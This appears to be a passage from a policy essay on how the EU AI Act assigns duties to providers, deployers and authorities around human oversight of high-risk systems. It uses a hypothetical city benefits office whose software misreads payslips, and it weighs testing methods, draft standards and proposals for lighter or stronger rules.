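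Another danger is that institutions comply only on paper. A manager could show staff a ten-minute video about automation bias and record it as training. Measured results are harder to fake than statements about procedure, but a manager could still test reviewers with 100 obvious errors and report an excellent detection rate. An outside auditor should choose the errors or at least inspect them.

Tighter control could also make officials less willing to use their judgement. Planted errors work only where there is a right answer. They can test whether an official notices a misread income, but not whether the official responds well to a mother whose hardship doesn't fit any category. If the city rewarded only what it could measure, officials might neglect such cases. The EDPS reasonably recommends guidance for decisions without a clear right answer, but officials would also need time to discuss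 difficult cases without worrying about their detection rate.

The hardest objection to answer is that institutions fail too. In the Dutch scandal, managers, courts and parliament failed the parents, and Robodebt's management created the targets that discouraged proper checks. Moving responsibility from an official to an institution doesn't help if the institution is pursuing the wrong result.

Laux's principles address this by dividing power between bodies with different interests, so that claimants don't depend on any single one. Green's first stage also helps, by requiring evidence before an agency has spent years defending its system. Neither can guarantee a good decision when the public, the government and the courts all favour harsh enforcement. But an agency that had to publish its reviewers' detection rate would find it harder to claim falsely that a human check was protecting people.

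## The organisational duties the AI Act places around the overseer

The AI Act requires the organisations around the reviewer to manage risks, keep records, report failures and answer to an authority. For new public benefits systems, these duties apply from December 2027. The Act does not require a benefits office to measure or publish how many wrong refusals its reviewers catch.

Suppose the city in the earlier examples buys software that reads housing benefit claims and recommends which ones to refuse. An official decides each claim. Nobody has noticed that the software mistakes monthly pay for weekly pay on some payslips. A claimant who earns €1,500 a month then appears to earn €6,500 (1,500 × 52 / 12), and the software recommends a refusal.

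### What the provider must do before the sale

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before selling the system, it must also test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance. A careful provider would test the system on payslips from hundreds of employers and might accept no more than one misread income in 1,000.

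The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider can display the pay period next to the income on the official's screen, but it can't hire more officials for the city. If each official has to decide 90 claims a day, the risk from that workload falls largely outside the provider's risk management.

It is also unclear whether the provider has to test the software together with the people who will check it. There is a good argument that it does, because testing must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including effective human oversight under Article 14. But Article 9 does not describe such a test, so a provider might test the software alone, report that it is 97 per cent accurate, and never learn how many of the remaining errors an official would catch.

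Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for building, testing and monitoring its product. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. At the city's supplier, one manager might be responsible for errors in reading documents, and another for passing on customers' complaints. Small companies can have simpler arrangements.

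The requirement for a quality management system is the closest the Act comes to the institutional oversight that Green and Laux propose, but it applies to the provider. The city has to follow the provider's instructions but needs no such system of its own, even though its managers set the officials' workload and targets.

Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically. The article lists what the logs must contain for remote biometric identification, but for benefits software it requires only that they cover events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring the system. A provider could log the software's recommendations but not the officials' decisions, leaving the city unable to calculate even an override rate from the logs.

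Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months would be too short for decisions about benefits. The pattern in the Dutch childcare case took years to emerge, and a claimant who appeals after eight months may need a record that the city has already deleted.

Finally, the system needs a conformity assessment, which the provider carries out itself for most uses on the high-risk list, including public benefits. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system complies, and registers the system in an EU database. No outside body has to confirm that an official could oversee the software effectively. Self-assessment is quick and avoids a wait for the few qualified inspectors, but the provider will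 lose sales if it finds that its own system doesn't comply.

### The city's assessment before first use

The city may not use the software if the provider hasn't registered it. The city must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment describes how, when and how often the city will use the system, along with four other matters that the city could cover briefly or in detail.

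| What the assessment must cover | What the city might write | Evidence the city could add |
|---|---|---|
| The groups of people likely to be affected | Housing benefit claimants, including disabled people | Refusal rates for each group in a trial |
| The specific risks of harm to them | The software may misread a claimant's income | The number of misread incomes in a trial |
| How the city will implement human oversight | An official reviews every recommended refusal | The share of planted wrong refusals that officials caught |
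| What the city will do if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A team leader investigates, and claimants can complain online | How long complaints take, and how often they lead to a change in the software |

The middle column would probably satisfy the wording of Article 27. The city has to describe its oversight measures and its arrangements for governance and complaints, but it doesn't have to show that they work. An office that planned to give its reviewers no explanation of a risk score, as the Dutch benefits office did, could describe that arrangement accurately and still complete the assessment.

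The city then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but doesn't need its approval to start. Green's proposal would have required evidence and a public decision at this point.

The city may also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. This saves work, but the earlier assessment may not fit, because two cities with the same software can have very different workloads. The city must update the assessment if the information becomes outdated, for example because it halves the number of reviewers.

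The Digital Omnibus on AI reduced the paperwork. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the city can now refer to or copy relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of describing the same matters twice. The change is sensible as long as the earlier assessment considered more than data protection.

### Who escapes the assessment

Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It leaves out most private employers. A supermarket chain that uses software to screen job applicants therefore does not have to assess the effect on the applicants' rights, although a public hospital using the same software does.

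Lawmakers may have reasoned that people can more easily avoid one employer among many than the state, a bank or a health insurer. That argument is weaker if many employers in a region use the same screening product, because an applicant it ranks badly for one employer could be ranked badly for the others too.

Private employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and must tell job applicants if such a system helps make decisions about them. The Act also allows member states to adopt laws that protect workers better, so a government could require an assessment from private employers without waiting for the EU.

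### When an official finds the fault

Six months after the launch, an official compares a refused claim with the payslip and sees that the claim lists the wrong income. Two colleagues find the same mistake. Article 26(5) requires the city to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the city has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's fundamental rights at risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system.

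The provider must then investigate the cause with the city. If the system doesn't comply with the Act, the provider has to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform other deployers where applicable. An official who notices a mistake in one city can therefore help protect claimants in another.

But if officials correct the income and move on to the next claim, and nobody counts the corrections, the city's managers may never have "reason" to think that anything is wrong. A city that looks hard for errors will have more to report than one that doesn't.

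The duty to suspend refers to risks that arise from use *in accordance with* the instructions, which creates another problem. Suppose the software works as the provider described, but the city ignores an instruction to spend at least ten minutes on each refusal. The city is breaking the Act, but it could argue that it only has to fix its staffing and can keep using the software in the meantime. The authority should reject that argument if claimants are losing money, but clearer wording would have avoided it.

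The city also needs a way to decide claims while the software is suspended. If it has moved most of its benefits staff to other jobs, claimants may wait months for a decision. The city's Article 27 assessment must cover what it will do if the risks materialise, and could include a plan to keep enough trained officials to decide urgent claims by hand.

A "serious incident" has stricter reporting rules. The city must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Under Article 73, the provider must normally report the incident to the authority within 15 days of learning of it. The definition includes deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A misread payslip may not qualify. The city might argue that it made an ordinary error under national benefits law, while a claimant could reply that the software had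 processed inaccurate personal data, contrary to the GDPR. The case for reporting would be stronger if the fault mainly affected disabled people.

Article 72 also requires the provider to monitor its systems after the sale and collect data on how they perform, including data from deployers. This could reveal faults too rare for one city to notice. If 50 cities each have two misread incomes a month, each city may miss the pattern, but the provider would have 100 cases a month. The cities would have to send the provider their corrections, and each city's software would have to record them in a comparable way.

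### The claimant and the outside bodies

Under Article 86, a claimant can ask the city for a clear and meaningful explanation of the software's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the claimant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not have to be solely automated, unlike under the right CK relied on in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so the city can't refuse an explanation on the ground that an official signed the letter.

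A good explanation would be very useful to the claimant with the misread payslip. If the city tells her that it refused the claim because she earns €6,500 a month, she can send the payslip again, but she won't find the mistake if it tells her only that the software considered her income and household size. Article 86 does not give her a new decision, so she still has to use the city's complaints procedure or go to court.

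The market surveillance authority can investigate the system and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, can obtain documentation created under the Act when they need it for their work. In certain situations, they can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests.

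These powers would have helped in the Dutch case, where the tax administration gave the data protection authority wrong written answers about nationality. A test could compare the scores of paired applications that differed only in citizenship. The authority would have to include the reviewers in the test to learn whether they corrected the software's errors.

### How organisations assess their systems now

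Much of this arrangement depends on organisations judging their own systems well. In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied how they do so in practice. It drew on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts, conducted between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

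None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly considered data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some also examined bias. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Some interviewees disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk.

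The interviews also showed a strong reliance on human oversight to reduce risks. FRA warns that oversight can't be the only solution and isn't necessarily the most effective one, especially when an organisation doesn't know how biased its software and overseers are. It found few examples and little evidence of which safeguards work. An organisation without such evidence may choose human review because it is familiar and easy to describe.

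Thirty-eight interviews in five countries can't show how common these habits are across the EU. The interviews also took place before the duties applied and before organisations had an official template, so practice may improve. Interviewees knew more about discrimination than those in a similar FRA study from 2020. But FRA noted that greater awareness did not necessarily lead to better assessments, which is a reason to doubt that a longer form will be enough.

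These duties may not apply to some simple systems. The Act covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on that definition exclude some long-established methods. FRA objects that simple statistical models can perform as well as complex ones and can also discriminate. A benefits office could try to present a short scorecard as ordinary software, even though a wrong refusal would harm the claimant just as much.

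### Checklists and experiments

Suppose an auditor wants to know if the city's oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, a paper by Langer, Lazar and Baum, compares two ways to find out. The auditor could use a checklist, with questions such as whether the official has adequate training, knows about automation bias, and has a stop button, or run an experiment to see if officials notice wrong recommendations and override them correctly.

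A small town can complete a checklist in an afternoon. But the city in the example could truthfully tick every box without knowing whether any of its officials has ever noticed a misread payslip. Experiments test directly whether officials notice such errors, but they take more time and need people who know how to design them.

An example shows how much more. Suppose the city wants to know if showing the original payslip beside the claim would raise the share of wrong refusals that officials catch from 60 to 70 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of wrong refusals it needs for each version of the screen is roughly

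(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 350.

If one in four test files contains a wrong refusal, officials must read 1,400 files with each version, or 2,800 in total. At ten minutes per file, that takes about 467 hours. A large city might manage this once, but not after every software update.

Each city would need far less time if the provider organised the experiment for all its customers. Shared among 50 cities, 467 hours is less than ten hours each. But Langer and colleagues stress that results from one setting may not apply in another. Officials who catch 70 per cent of errors in a quiet test room may catch far fewer at the end of a busy month. The provider could therefore test the design of the screen once, and each city could check its own staff with a few planted errors.

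Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. This would save money, but the most worrying checklist may be one that gives a clear result because every box is ticked, although nobody has tested anything. It would be safer to base the decision to run an experiment on the stakes. If a wrong decision can take away a family's main income, a city should test its reviewers however good the checklist looks.

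An experiment also needs a pass mark. The paper warns that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and organisations can always justify their choice afterwards as the best possible. The city could prevent this by deciding before the test that it will change its procedure if officials catch fewer than, say, 80 per cent of wrong refusals. Article 9 already requires providers to set thresholds before they test the system.

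Some aims are difficult to test by either method. Fairness has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy all of them at once. It is also hard to measure whether an official "remains aware" of automation bias, but the city can instead measure what the official does with a wrong recommendation.

### The unfinished standards

The Act leaves much of this detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

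The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes the time an overseer has to react, "overload and conflict", and reviews of who is responsible for oversight. These topics cover some of the conditions that Article 14 leaves out.

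The draft also has a section on testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. This is an advance, but the section is less than a page long, so providers will probably have to work out much of the method themselves. According to DIN, the standard is aimed mainly at organisations that put systems on the market or into service, so a provider could follow it carefully and still sell the software to a city that has too few reviewers.

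Other standards are at different stages:

- **Risk management.** CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, sent a draft to their members for comment in May 2026 (CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). It covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and considers the needs of vulnerable people, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation.
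- **Logging.** CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a draft from the same month. It could settle whether logs should record what the official decided.
- **Quality management.** The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, but the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed the standard as not yet harmonised. Following it would not yet give a provider the legal presumption.

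According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that lets them skip the final vote if the response to a draft is positive and deal with any comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, a claimants' group that finds the bias test too weak may have to wait for a second edition.

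Such groups also have to find out what is in the drafts, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for the one on human oversight. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters here because the standards will influence what "effective" oversight means in practice, and the people who depend on that oversight have little part in writing them.

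The Commission has made more progress with the Article 27 template. It published a draft on 16 November 2026 and will accept comments until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The template follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with a notice explaining who must carry out an assessment and when. Deployers will have to use the final version once it is ready. The Commission also invited them to try the draft on their own systems, which should show whether the questions are clear.

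The Catalan data protection authority released free software that rates four indicators of risk for each right a system affects (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The software could help a small town that has never considered any right except data protection, but if the town overestimates its reviewers, its score will be too favourable.

### Whether authorities can check

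Since most organisations will assess themselves, it matters how often someone else checks the results. FRA argues that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money, staff and expertise in fundamental rights. Its 2024 study of data protection authorities found that some already struggled to carry out their duties, partly because EU laws such as the AI Act kept adding to them. Under the Act, these authorities will supervise high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice.

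A country with 2,000 high-risk systems and ten inspectors, each examining eight systems a year, would need 25 years to examine every system once. The authority would therefore have to choose which systems to inspect, and the assessments it receives under Article 27 could help. If each city reports how many planted errors its officials caught, the authority can start with the lowest figures, and perhaps also check the suspiciously high ones. It can't tell which city to visit if they all write that "an official reviews each refusal".

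Outsiders could do some of this work if they could see the assessments in full. A local newspaper or a disability group may know more than a distant inspector about how the city treats claimants, and could ask better questions. But FRA notes that organisations don't necessarily have to publish the full results.

### The case for lighter duties

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already overregulates high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". The delay does leave most of the work in place. A small provider that couldn't afford the documentation in 2026 may not be able to afford it in 2027 either. Banks welcomed the extra time, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

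Uncertainty adds to the cost. FRA cites a 2023 study in which the organisation Applied AI examined more than 100 business systems and found it unclear whether 40 per cent of them were high-risk. That study predates the final law and the Commission's guidelines, so the share may now be lower. But a company has to pay for legal advice even if the rules turn out not to apply. Langer and colleagues warn that small businesses may put off using AI because they can't tell what compliance requires. If the software would have made fewer mistakes than the existing staff, the delay leaves the people it was meant to serve worse off.

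These are good reasons to remove duplication. The Act already lets banks meet some of its monitoring and quality management duties by following financial services law, and the Omnibus simplified technical documentation for smaller companies. These reasons are much weaker for removing logs or incident reports, because without them the city might never discover the misread payslips.

Not all companies want lighter rules. Several people FRA interviewed thought the Act could help providers build better systems and compete on equal terms. A provider that pays for careful testing is at a disadvantage if its competitors can sell untested software more cheaply.

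### The case for stronger duties

Consumer and human rights organisations want stronger requirements in Article 27. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for public participation. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European national human rights institutions, recommends that assessors have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. It also asks for meaningful transparency and effective remedies. In November 2026, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act, according to Uuk.

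Involving claimants could reveal problems that tests miss. A claimant who cleans offices for three employers could tell the city that two pay her weekly and the third monthly, a combination the provider may never have tested. The city would have to ask her before it bought the software, and probably pay her for her time.

Extending Article 27 to all private employers would be harder to justify. A shop that uses screening software to hire two people a year would spend more on the assessment than on the software. But a private company that screens 100,000 applicants is also exempt, even though it can affect far more people than most city benefits offices. A threshold based on the number of people affected would be fairer than the present division, although companies just above it would have a reason to split up their recruitment.

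The most useful addition would be a duty to report how well oversight works. For a high-stakes system, the city would state how many wrong recommendations it had used to test its officials, how many they caught, and who chose the test cases. This would take more time than describing the procedure, but the city could save some of that time by writing shorter descriptions. The Commission could add the question to its template before finalising it. However, a template can't create duties that Article 27 doesn't contain, so a city could probably answer that it had not run a test. Lawmakers would have to amend the Act to require one.
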